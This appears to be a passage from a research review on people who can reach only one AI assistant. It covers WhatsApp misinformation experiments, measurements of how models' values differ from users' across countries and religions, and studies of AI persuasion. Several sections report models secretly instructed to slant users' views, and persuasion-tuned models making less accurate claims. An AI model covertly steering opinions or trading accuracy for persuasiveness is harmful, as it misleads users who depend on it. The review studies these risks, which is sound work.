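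The two figures can both be right. A person who ran out of data once, two years ago, could count towards the 30% and still name forgetfulness as her usual reason. The panel also covered richer Brazilians and probably missed many of those with the least data. Still, the panel's answers suggest that free data alone would not lead most people to check what they read.

Poorer people depend more on free apps. In the panel, 18% of internet users in classes D and E got their daily information only through messaging apps and social media, compared with 13% of all users. Only 27% of classes D and E visited news websites daily, compared with 58% of classes A and B.

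### Experiments on WhatsApp and false rumours

*Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment before Brazil's 2022 presidential election that tested whether an app causes people to see or believe false stories. Surveys cannot show this, because people who use the app heavily differ from those who don't.

Because the researchers could not reasonably ask Brazilians to give up WhatsApp, they paid people to turn off automatic downloads of pictures, video and audio, and to avoid opening any by hand. These files carry most of the false stories on the app. According to the team's slides, *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, 773 people enrolled. The researchers randomly assigned some to follow these rules for three weeks and others for only three days.

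After the vote, participants looked at eight headlines, four true and four false. For each one they said whether they had seen the story before (a measure of exposure) and whether they thought it was true (a measure of belief).

A follow-up in 2024 covered elections in Brazil, India and South Africa. It enrolled 2,426 people, of whom 2,220 remained in the final sample (Ventura and Tucker, 2025, *Deactivation Experiments*). For four weeks, participants either avoided media on WhatsApp or limited their use of the app to a few minutes a day. A comparison group again changed its behaviour for three days. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* gives the main results.

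| Outcome | Brazil, 2022 | Brazil, India and South Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering false stories | Fell by 0.38 standard deviations | Fell |
| Remembering true news | Fell by less | Fell |
| Telling true stories from false ones | No change on average | No change |
| Political attitudes | No change in polarisation | No change |
| Well-being | No change | Improved |

A fall of 0.38 standard deviations is substantial. If scores follow a bell curve, someone in the middle would drop to where about 65% of people remember more false stories than she does. WhatsApp was therefore an important source of false stories for these Brazilians, but avoiding its media for a few weeks did not, on average, make them better at recognising falsehoods.

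Exposure can fall without belief changing because people also judge stories they have never seen:

P(believes) = P(seen) × P(believes | seen) + P(not seen) × P(believes | not seen)

Suppose 40% of voters have seen a rumour. Of those, 35% believe it, while 30% of the other voters find it plausible when a researcher shows it to them. Overall, 32% believe it. If exposure falls to 25% and nothing else changes, that share falls only to about 31%. As this invented example shows, exposure matters little when people already accept or reject a story because of their politics.

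The average in Brazil also combined opposite changes. People who had been receiving political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who had rarely received it became worse. The second group may have become worse because they had little political information to begin with and lost some of what was true. Ventura and Tucker describe the small 2022 experiment as low-powered, so results for subgroups are less certain than the averages.

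Both experiments lasted only a few weeks, and participants could still watch television or read news websites. The experiments therefore cannot show how relying on one app for years affects a person with few other sources.

### From a list of sites to a single assistant

Free Basics limited users to a list of approved sites. An assistant has no such list, so it can answer a question about a court ruling or a crop disease even if no local website has adapted its pages for a free tier. It may also pass on reporting from outlets as small as those Free Basics left out in Myanmar, although those outlets would gain no visitors. It is clear from how assistants work that they can cover more than Free Basics did, but we can still only infer how much more their captive users learn.

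An assistant can also make checking easier. Suppose a friend forwards the woman in Harare a message saying that the contraceptive injection makes women infertile. With a WhatsApp-only bundle, she could not open a medical website, but she could probably paste the message into Meta AI and get an answer in seconds. That would help with two obstacles the Brazilian panel identified, lack of time and not knowing how to check. It would help less with people who forget to check or aren't interested.

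She would then have no easy way to check the assistant. If it cites a health ministry page, she would probably need general data to open the link, because the page is outside WhatsApp. This is an inference from what WhatsApp-only bundles cover, not the result of testing Meta AI's links on Zimbabwean networks, and an operator could make some sites free. A link she cannot open may even make a wrong answer look well supported.

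The assistant could quote the relevant sentence from the page and give its author and date, which would use almost no extra data. She would still have to trust that the quote was accurate. But she could read the sentence to a nurse or ask a relative with data to open the page, which she couldn't do with an unsourced answer.

People need to know where information comes from because they trust some sources more than others. In the panel, Cetic.br found that 48% of Brazilian internet users distrusted traditional news outlets always or most of the time, compared with 39% for friends and family on social media. Someone reading Free Basics could see whether a story came from the BBC or from a site she had never heard of. An assistant may combine a ministry leaflet, a newspaper report and an anonymous post in one paragraph, and unless it names them, she cannot decide how much to trust each one.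 None of the Free Basics or WhatsApp studies tested whether leaving out source names makes people worse at judging information.

The WhatsApp experiments are only a partial guide to how people treat an assistant's answers. Rumours reach people unasked, often from someone they know, whereas people ask an assistant a question because they want an answer. The results are a reason not to assume that people believe whatever an assistant tells them, but they don't show that its answers have little effect.

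An assistant is also harder to audit than Free Basics was. Global Voices could publish screenshots and a list of selected services in each country's version. An assistant has no fixed contents to list, so researchers have to question it at length in each language its users speak.

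## How far assistants' values differ from their users'

Researchers compare an assistant's values with those of the people it serves by asking it questions that many of those people have already answered. Most use the World Values Survey, whose latest round asked people in 66 countries about religion, family, work and politics between 2017 and 2022. If an assistant answers much more like Americans than like Egyptians, its values probably lean American, but the size of the measured difference depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

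### Measuring the gap

Suppose people answer a survey question about whether children suffer when their mother works for pay, and a researcher asks an assistant the same question 100 times. The percentages below are invented.

| Answer | People in the country | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 40% | 10% |
| Agree | 30% | 20% |
| Disagree | 20% | 30% |
| Strongly disagree | 10% | 40% |

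A common measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the number of steps along the scale that the average answer would have to move for the two columns to match. To calculate it, the researcher compares running totals. After the first answer the totals are 40% and 10%, after the second 70% and 30%, and after the third 90% and 60%. The differences are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to one step. Dividing by three, the largest possible move, gives a distance of 0.33. For a question with K answers,

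d = (|F₁ − G₁| + … + |F₍K−1₎ − G₍K−1₎|) / (K − 1)

where Fₖ and Gₖ are the shares of people and of the assistant's replies that fall in the first k answers. A distance of 0 means that the columns match, and 1 means that they are as far apart as the scale allows. The researcher averages the distance over many questions, then repeats the test with other countries, languages and wordings.

Some researchers record only one reply to each question, so the distance they measure cannot reach zero unless everyone in the country gives the same answer. In the example, the smallest distance they could measure is 0.27, for an assistant that always replied "agree".

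In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues used this kind of measure to compare language models with groups of Americans. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' opinions were close to those of younger, college-educated liberals. Also in 2023, Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries with a question set called GlobalOpinionQA. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Tao and colleagues tested five of OpenAI's GPT models in 2024 and found that the models' values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

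### Whose answers current models resemble

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on 101 of the survey's questions. The study covered 13 countries, including Egypt, Morocco, Kenya, India, Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. Each model first answered in English with no mention of a country. The researchers then asked in the local language, added a sentence such as "I am from Kenya", or asked the model to predict how someone from Kenya would answer.

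| Model | Distance from people surveyed | Moved closer when asked in the local language | Moved closer when the user named her country | Moved closer when asked to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.31 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.034 |

A negative number means that the answers moved away from those of the people surveyed. GPT-5.4's answers moved about ten times as far toward local opinion when it was asked to predict that opinion as when the user only said where she lived. It evidently has some information about what people in these countries think, but uses little of it by default. The Zimbabwean mother might therefore learn more about local opinion by asking what families around her usually do about roora than by mentioning that she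 lives in Zimbabwe.

The distances in the first column look large partly because Wedgwood and colleagues recorded one reply per question. The distances therefore include disagreement among people in the same country. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, instead asked models to state a percentage for every answer, and they measured GPT-5's average distance from 66 countries at only about 0.14. The two studies used different questions and models, but the difference in method probably explains much of the gap in their results, so comparisons within a study are safer than between studies.

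In the study by Liu and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the United States and Chile, each at a distance of about 0.10, and was furthest from Egypt and Myanmar, at about 0.21. Chile ranks near the top partly because Chileans are close to world opinion in general, since the average of all countries matched them even better than the model did. The world average also matched most other countries better than the model did, especially developing ones such as Egypt, Myanmar and Libya, but it matched Americans about as well as the model did.

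Although these rankings suggest that the models have Western values, a model can be nearer to Americans than to Egyptians and still be unlike Americans. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 survey respondents on ten broad values, such as tradition, security and self-direction. Most models were further from the country they most resembled than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other (0.484 on the paper's scale). The leading models were mostly nearest to a type of person who scores high on novelty, power and independence, a type that made up only about one in ten respondents. About 92% of the distance came from a shift in the models' average position, not from their answers varying too little.

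Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) compared what people in various countries consider important in their culture with what leading models emphasise, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the models' errors. A user who compared two assistants would often find the same distorted picture of her country in both. The study covers only how models portray cultures, though, and their advice on moral questions may differ more.

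### Religion and family

The clearest gap is over religion. When GPT-5.4 had to predict how people in a given country would answer religious questions, its replies were 0.38 closer to theirs, on a scale from 0 to 1, than its default answers were. Those default answers must therefore have been at least 0.38 away on average. For questions about the state's role in the economy, the same reasoning gives a minimum of about 0.17. Wedgwood and colleagues saw little improvement on democracy and trust in institutions, but the models' default answers may still have been far from local opinion there, because a model can also predict that opinion poorly. GPT-5.4, for instance, failed to predict China's unusually high trust in institutions and overestimated India's.

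Tests of ordinary advice also show a gap over religion. Wingate and colleagues asked 27 models about subjects such as grief, forgiveness and infidelity, without mentioning faith. A reply passed if it referred to any religion, religious practice or religious leader, for example by suggesting prayer or a visit to an imam. In every category, the models mentioned religion less than a survey of 1,125 Americans suggested they should. They brought it up more readily when asked what happens after death than about a failing marriage.

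The size of that gap is less certain than its direction. The researchers, most of them at religious universities, started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which the models differed most from people's expectations, so the benchmark is good for exposing the problem but poor for measuring how common it is. The expectations also came from Americans. A churchgoing woman in Harare might want a reference to prayer even more than they did, but the survey included nobody in her position.

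However, the models also favour some religions over atheism. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models by telling them that a user had belonged to one religion all her life and felt drawn to another. The study covered every ordered pair of 14 religious identities, including atheism, and used GPT-5.4 to score how encouraging each reply was. On average, the models favoured joining the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths over leaving them. They were least favourable to atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. Some of this may be reasonable, because certain religions rarely accept converts. But a user who asks only about her own conversion cannot tell that someone converting in the opposite direction would get warmer encouragement.

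In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a husband who wants his wife to give up work. The users were presented as coming from ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Brazil and Mexico. Another model rated how strongly each reply favoured personal choice. Claude and GPT-5.4 averaged about 4.6 out of 5, and Gemini almost 4.4.

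These scores partly reflect how Jeripity Venkata wrote the dilemmas. Before asking what to do, the wife says she doesn't want to give up her career, so even a traditional adviser might begin with her wishes. A fairer test would add a wife who wants to stay at home while her relatives push her to work. Replies that favoured what the wife wanted in both cases would lean towards personal choice, while replies that favoured her career both times would lean towards paid work for women.

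### The same question in another language

Researchers disagree about whether asking in a local language brings an assistant closer to local opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues found that it made almost no difference or made the match worse. Liu and colleagues found that it helped in more than 82% of 240 comparisons across eight languages. For example, GPT-5's distance from Chinese opinion fell from 0.17 to 0.14 when they asked in Chinese.

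Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. If a model's estimate of how many people agree rises from 30% to 35%, a study that scores percentages detects the change, but one that scores single replies may not. The effect of language also differs between models. Jeripity Venkata named the same country in English and local-language prompts, and found that the local language made Claude's advice slightly more family-minded and Gemini's slightly more individualist.

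In languages with little written text, a model's poor comprehension can look like a difference in values. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, surveyed 205 Sri Lankans online and identified 40 values that most of them endorsed. They then wrote 1,000 test questions in English and Sinhala, the country's most widely spoken language. For each question, the model had to decide whether one, both or neither of two statements was justifiable. Even newer and larger models did worse in Sinhala than in English. Further training on Sri Lankan material and general Sinhala instructions made models from the Qwen family more accurate and reduced the number of invalid replies. Some of the earlier errors were therefore probably failures to follow Sinhala instructions rather than disagreements with Sri Lankans.

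There is less evidence about African languages. Wedgwood and colleagues used English in their tests for Kenya and Arabic for Egypt and Morocco, while Jeripity Venkata used English for Nigeria. Those results don't show what an assistant would advise a Kenyan in Swahili or the trader in Harare in Shona.

### What researchers have measured in Meta's models

Until July 2026, outsiders could hardly run large tests on Muse Spark, the model that Meta released that April. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing AI in Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages of Namibia and Angola, says that they could use it only by typing into Meta's website. In July Meta opened an interface that lets developers send questions automatically. The planners had tried a few prompts by hand and thought that Muse Spark wrote both languages noticeably better than its competitors. That is encouraging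 for people who want an assistant in a neglected language, but how well a model writes a language doesn't show what advice it gives.

The value measurements come from Meta's older Llama models. Muthugala and colleagues included Llama 3.3 in their Sri Lankan test, and Israelsen and colleagues found that every model they tested, including two versions of Llama 4, treated religions unevenly. These results may not apply to Meta AI today, because it runs on a different model, Muse Spark, and Meta can add its own system instructions.

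### Can a questionnaire predict advice?

Small changes in the wording of a question or the order of its options can alter a model's answer. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, showed that PaLM, a Google model from 2022, answered differently when asked how important religion was than when asked how unimportant it was. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes research in which models' answers to political surveys became statistically random once researchers corrected for the position of each option.

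Even technical settings can change the measured distance between a model's values and people's. When a model writes a reply, it can either pick the most likely next word every time or draw at random from several likely ones. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tried both with a small model from Mistral. Measured by squared differences, the model's answers were 0.022 from Americans' with random draws and 0.188 without them, more than the 0.069 between Germans' and Iranians' answers.

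The models tested were small or old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But the results are a reason to distrust any ranking based on a single wording, and to ask for tests that vary the phrasing, the order of answers and the settings.

Forced choices are also unlike conversation, since someone who asks about her daughter's marriage doesn't ask the assistant to rate tradition from 1 to 10. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected survey answers and responses to concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. People's general values only weakly predicted what they put first in a particular situation, so researchers have little reason to assume that an assistant's questionnaire answers predict its advice well.

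Open-ended tests avoid this problem but usually rely on another model to score the replies, which may have the same lean. Israelsen and colleagues reduced this risk by having six people rate 28 replies. In 88% of comparisons, GPT-5.4's score was within one point of theirs on a seven-point scale. A finding is most convincing when both methods support it, as they do for the finding on religion. The evidence on family advice is weaker because it depends heavily on how one person worded ten questions.

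### Disagreement inside a country

National averages hide disagreement within countries. Yao and colleagues found that their estimates of a community's values shifted when they included only some of its groups. When models imitated a community, they also reflected certain groups more than others. For example, an assistant could move closer to the Kenyan average by expressing values more like those of Nairobi graduates, while moving further from those of farmers in the north.

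Matching the average on every question does not guarantee that an assistant resembles any real group either, because people's opinions tend to go together. For instance, those who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these patterns. The Mistral setting with the best average match to Americans combined answers in a way few Americans would, and its pattern differed more from the American one than any two countries' patterns in the study differed from each other.

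The same difficulty affects tests that treat majority opinion as correct. Muthugala and colleagues kept any value that more than half of their respondents endorsed. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but a model could get a perfect score without reflecting the views of 49% of its users.

### When a gap is not a fault

An assistant should sometimes disagree with most of its users. If most people in a town wrongly believed that the contraceptive injection caused lasting infertility, an assistant that agreed with them would mislead the woman in Harare.

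Matching local opinion can also conflict with people's rights. Johnson found that when PaLM was asked a survey question about whether people would object to having homosexuals as neighbours, its answers were closest to those in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands. A close match with Russian opinion would be undesirable if it led an assistant to help a landlord turn away a gay tenant. Some users would object that refusing to help the landlord imports foreign values, and the standard does come from outside the local majority. But the tenant is also a user and has more to lose from the assistant's answer.

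A gap is more troubling on questions such as roora, where people disagree about what matters. Even there, an assistant that fairly explains both sides doesn't need to share the majority's view. A forced-choice survey can't detect such a reply because the assistant must pick one answer. Researchers would learn more by checking whether the assistant leaves out local reasons, as Wingate and colleagues did for religion.

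### Where a lean comes from

To find out which stage of an assistant's development caused a lean in its values, researchers need to compare versions that differ in only one respect, because measuring the lean alone does not identify its cause.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Text from the first stage of training | The same model before and after its later training |
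| Raters and examples used in later training | Two versions of one starting model, trained on different people's judgements |
| Behavioural specification | Two versions trained in the same way under different written rules |
| System instructions | The same model inside the product and through a developer's interface |
| Legal pressure | Versions from before and after a new rule, or the same service in two countries |

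Zhang and colleagues, who made the first of these comparisons, found that later training shifted the average values of several families of models and made their answers less varied. It moved Qwen models almost directly towards the human average. It moved early Llama models in a quite different direction, though the difference shrank in newer Llama models. The effect of later training therefore depends on the developer's choices. But some values were hard to change in later training. In one Qwen model, the researchers classed tradition as a value that only the first stage of training could reshape.

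There is weaker evidence that written rules shape an assistant's values. In Anthropic's experiment, using a constitution from the American public barely changed how closely the model matched Americans' political opinions. Wingate and colleagues read OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution and found almost no mention of religion, so they concluded that its absence from advice was probably unplanned. A general rule could still have contributed, because an assistant that learns not to volunteer opinions on sensitive matters may also stop suggesting prayer. To test this, researchers would have to change only that rule and ask the assistant about grief again.

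Jeripity Venkata suggests that Anthropic's principles explain why Claude favours personal choice. But GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained under a different specification, scored almost the same. Similar training text, similar raters or training one model on another's output could each explain the similar scores. They could also explain the shared errors reported in *Cultural Authenticity*, which attributes those errors to the data.

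Legal pressure is easiest to see on subjects a government has singled out. According to Ball and Hackemann, China's regulator reportedly has companies prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are acceptable, and DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. But on Liu and colleagues' general survey questions, DeepSeek-R1's answers followed much the same pattern as GPT-4's and were closer to those of the United States than to those of China. The law seems to have changed what the model may say about certain political subjects without giving it typical Chinese views on family or faith.

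Ball and Hackemann report that in the United States, the Trump administration has pressured companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. Researchers would need dated copies of a model and its instructions to tell whether a later change in its answers came from that pressure, from new training data or from the company's own preferences. Companies rarely keep old versions available for long, so someone has to record the answers while each version is still available.

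A researcher can also run one of DeepSeek's published models on a private computer and compare its answers with those from the company's app. If a refusal occurs only in the app, a filter or system instruction probably caused it, whereas a refusal that occurs in both probably comes from training. Meta's new interface allows a similar comparison, because a researcher could ask the same questions about roora, in Shona, to Muse Spark directly and to Meta AI in WhatsApp. If both use the same version of the model, a consistent difference would probably come from what Meta adds for WhatsApp users.

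## Whether one assistant's answers change what people believe

An assistant can lean towards one side of a question without changing anyone's mind. To test whether it changes minds, researchers usually ask people for their opinion, let them talk with a model, and then ask again. They compare any change with that of people who talked about something else or used no model.

The results depend heavily on what the researchers told the model to do. Models told to persuade can change people's opinions a lot, at least for a while, but models answering in their usual way have had much smaller effects, and sometimes none that researchers could detect. A default assistant normally isn't told to persuade, so the smaller effects are a better indication of its influence.

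### Models told to persuade

In the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 adults in Britain. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, people's agreement with the model's position was 9.4 points higher on a 0-to-100 scale than a control group's. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

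Models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with claims that sounded factual. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. But the instructions and training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For example, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to argue using information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

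Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders. In conversations about British policies with 4,055 people, the models moved opinions by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9. When the researchers limited one model to replies of about 50 words, sent after a minute and a half, it lost its advantage over the best-coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. An assistant that keeps its answers short for a phone screen may therefore be less persuasive, although the test changed length and speed together.

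Whether participants thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. But when the researchers asked 2,782 people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether talking to a model changed voters' views during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and before a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. It did, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. In the American election, a six-minute conversation with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that participants knew the model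 would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain.

These experiments are relevant to captive users if a company or government orders their only assistant to take a side.

### Models with a hidden slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to form opinions on obscure subjects and to divide a city's spare budget between four services. Some participants used a version of GPT-3.5 that had been secretly instructed to lean liberal or conservative. After talking with the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Noticing the bias did not reduce its effect, although people who knew more about AI moved slightly less.

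A slanted assistant can also affect people who only want help with writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set to argue for one side. The suggestions changed what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

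One explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with an opinionated assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ones it suggests. The Zimbabwean mother might be influenced this way if she asked Meta AI to draft a message to her future in-laws about roora, even without asking for its advice.

Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out whether someone could use such a tool to shift opinion. An ordinary assistant is unlikely to push one view so consistently.

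### Models that answer in their usual way

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 935 registered voters before the 2024 American presidential election. Of these, 695 had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, but Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Among people who started out neutral, 24% moved towards him. The researchers could not tell which feature of the conversations caused the change. They had also instructed the models to discuss the candidates, which an assistant would not normally do unless the user raised the subject.

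In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading AI-written history, without any conversation, changes people's opinions. They gave 1,912 Americans summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's account, while others read one that GPT-4o had written without instructions to take a side. Both were factually accurate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), opinions on related issues averaged 3.47 among those who read Wikipedia's account and 3.57 among those who read GPT-4o's.

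That difference is 2.5% of the scale's range, and it was not statistically significant when liberals, moderates and conservatives were analyzed separately. It is also a difference between two sources, either of which may be biased. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), a press release about the study, suggests that modest effects like this could build up with frequent use, but participants read the summaries only once.

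The best evidence that an ordinary lean has little effect comes from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), in which American voters discussed a policy issue with a model. When the researchers told the model to argue one side, opinions moved over 10 points further than in ordinary conversations. The researchers detected no effect in the ordinary conversations, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter.

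The same team had found that most models answered policy questions much like strong Democrats. Their questionnaire allowed only "support" or "oppose", while a conversation allows other answers. This difference may be why people who talked with the model did not shift toward the lean that the questionnaire measured.

Speech may affect opinions differently from text. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations changed people's opinions even when the model was not explicitly instructed to persuade, and the direction and size of the change depended on the stance the model took.

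One conversation with an ordinary assistant therefore probably moves opinions by at most two or three points in 100, and possibly not at all. An effect that large is most plausible when the assistant takes a recognisable position on something the user knows little about.

### Who took part

These experiments had roughly 90,000 participants, nearly all in Britain or the United States. None of the researchers set out to recruit people who were poor or lacked other sources of information, so no participant is known to be a captive user. Some were surely poor by their own country's standards, but they could all get online to complete a survey.

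*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that AI suggestions made participants in India write in a more Western style. The study did not measure what they believed.

It is unclear whether users with no alternative would be easier to sway. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, people who followed the news or were interested in politics changed their opinions about as much as those who weren't. Ghosh and colleagues describe a different experiment, in which groups of AI agents had more influence on younger and less educated people. Neither experiment compared people who had one source of information with similar people who had several.

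### An independent channel on Russian television

Studies of television offer better evidence on what happens when people have few sources. In 1999, NTV was Russia's only national television channel independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared that year's parliamentary election results in places with and without NTV's signal.

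NTV's reach depended largely on transmitters that the Soviet state had built for an educational channel, so much of the variation had little to do with local politics in 1999. This matters because a channel may choose to broadcast in cities that already favour the opposition, in which case a simple comparison could mislead. The researchers also accounted for other differences between places, such as earlier election results. As a check, they looked at the 1995 election, before NTV had expanded, and found that places that later received it had not voted differently.

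They estimated that NTV cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and reduced turnout by 3.8 points.

These effects are far larger than those of Fox News in the United States, where viewers had many other channels. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated in *The Fox News Effect* (2007) that the channel's arrival in a town raised the Republican vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The contrast suggests that a source has more influence where people have fewer alternatives, but the cases also differ in other ways. For instance, the Russian government's party was only a few months old, so voters had little time to form an opinion of it.

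NTV gave viewers dissenting coverage alongside state channels that supported the government, so its effect is better evidence for the value of a second assistant than for the influence of a sole one. NTV also had an advantage over any assistant, because people who switched on for a film could end up watching the news, while an assistant mostly responds to questions.

### Free access that students did not use

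In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested whether people would use a wider choice of sources if they had one. They gave a random subset of about 1,800 university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to a tool that bypassed China's internet censorship. Random selection meant that later differences between the groups could not come from some students having been more curious or more critical of the government to begin with.

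Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students who were offered the tool did not use it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. The researchers also paid some students, again chosen at random, for correct answers to quizzes based on foreign news. These students kept reading such news after the payments stopped. They learned more about events the government had censored, became more pessimistic about China's economy and trusted the government less.

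The experiment shows that restricting people's news can affect their beliefs, and that lifting the restriction may not be enough. Students without encouragement did not know the value of the news they were missing, much like the Google users who came to like Bing only after someone paid them to try it. If Meta readmitted other assistants to WhatsApp in Zimbabwe, many people might never message them. Two weeks of guided use, perhaps with small rewards for comparing two assistants' answers, could do more than access alone.

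Unlike users with no alternative, the Beijing students had many domestic sources, although the government censored all of them. They were also educated and could afford internet access. People with less schooling and less internet access might respond differently to the same encouragement.

### Reasons to expect less influence

People may discount what machines tell them, which is one reason to doubt that assistants change many minds. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Americans distrusted headlines with that label even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes conversations in which ChatGPT tried to correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about the economy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had first warned people that it was biased against their party.

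Users with no alternative seldom get such a warning. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which people saw chatbots as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them than human sources, which made them more open to views they disagreed with. Any distrust that a label creates may also fade once an argument starts, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

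Another reason is that people mostly ask assistants practical questions, and a request for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet leaves little room for a political lean. But political use isn't rare. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) surveyed the British public about the week before the 2024 general election. Up to 32% of chatbot users had asked one for political information relevant to their vote. In the paper's experiments, talking with a model improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the web. An assistant's influence can therefore benefit people, particularly those who cannot search the web.

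Answers to practical questions can also carry values. In the experiment on hidden slants, 81% of participants' first questions about the obscure subjects simply asked what the subject was, yet Fisher and colleagues found that the slant still affected their opinions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending. Chatbots that framed the subject around particular values changed people's choices without using misinformation or open partisanship. The woman in Harare would probably call her question about the contraceptive injection practical, but the answer could treat her church's teaching as an obstacle, a duty or her own affair.

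The remaining reason is that captive users have other sources of information. A person with only one assistant may still have a radio, a nurse, a congregation and a large family, and she may trust all of them more than WhatsApp. Their corrections will not always be right. If the assistant rightly tells the woman that the injection doesn't cause lasting infertility, her neighbours may talk her out of believing it. Relatives can also pass on what the assistant told them, although the Beijing students told their roommates only a little of what they had learned.

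### An estimate for a million users

Suppose that a million people can use only one assistant and that it leans the same way on a question for all of them. Their combined change of opinion would be roughly

total shift = N × q × d × r × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of users, and q is the share of them who raise the question. The average shift in belief after one conversation is d, in points on a 0-to-100 scale, and r is the share of that shift that lasts. Other sources then correct a share c of the remaining shift.

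| Quantity | Low value | High value | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users who raise the question (q) | 5% | 32% | 6.4 |
| Shift per conversation (d) | 0.2 points | 2.5 points | 12.5 |
| Part that lasts (r) | 15% | 42% | 2.8 |
| Share corrected by other sources (c) | 75% | 0% | 4 |
| Average shift across all million users | 0.0004 points | 0.34 points | About 900 |

The high value for q is the British figure for political questions before an election. The high value for d is the difference between GPT-4o's summaries and Wikipedia's, converted to a 100-point scale. The values for r come from the two British follow-ups, after about ten months and after one month. The low values for q and d, and the 75% for c, are guesses.

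The combined shift is equivalent to about four people moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement with the low values, and about 3,400 with the high values.

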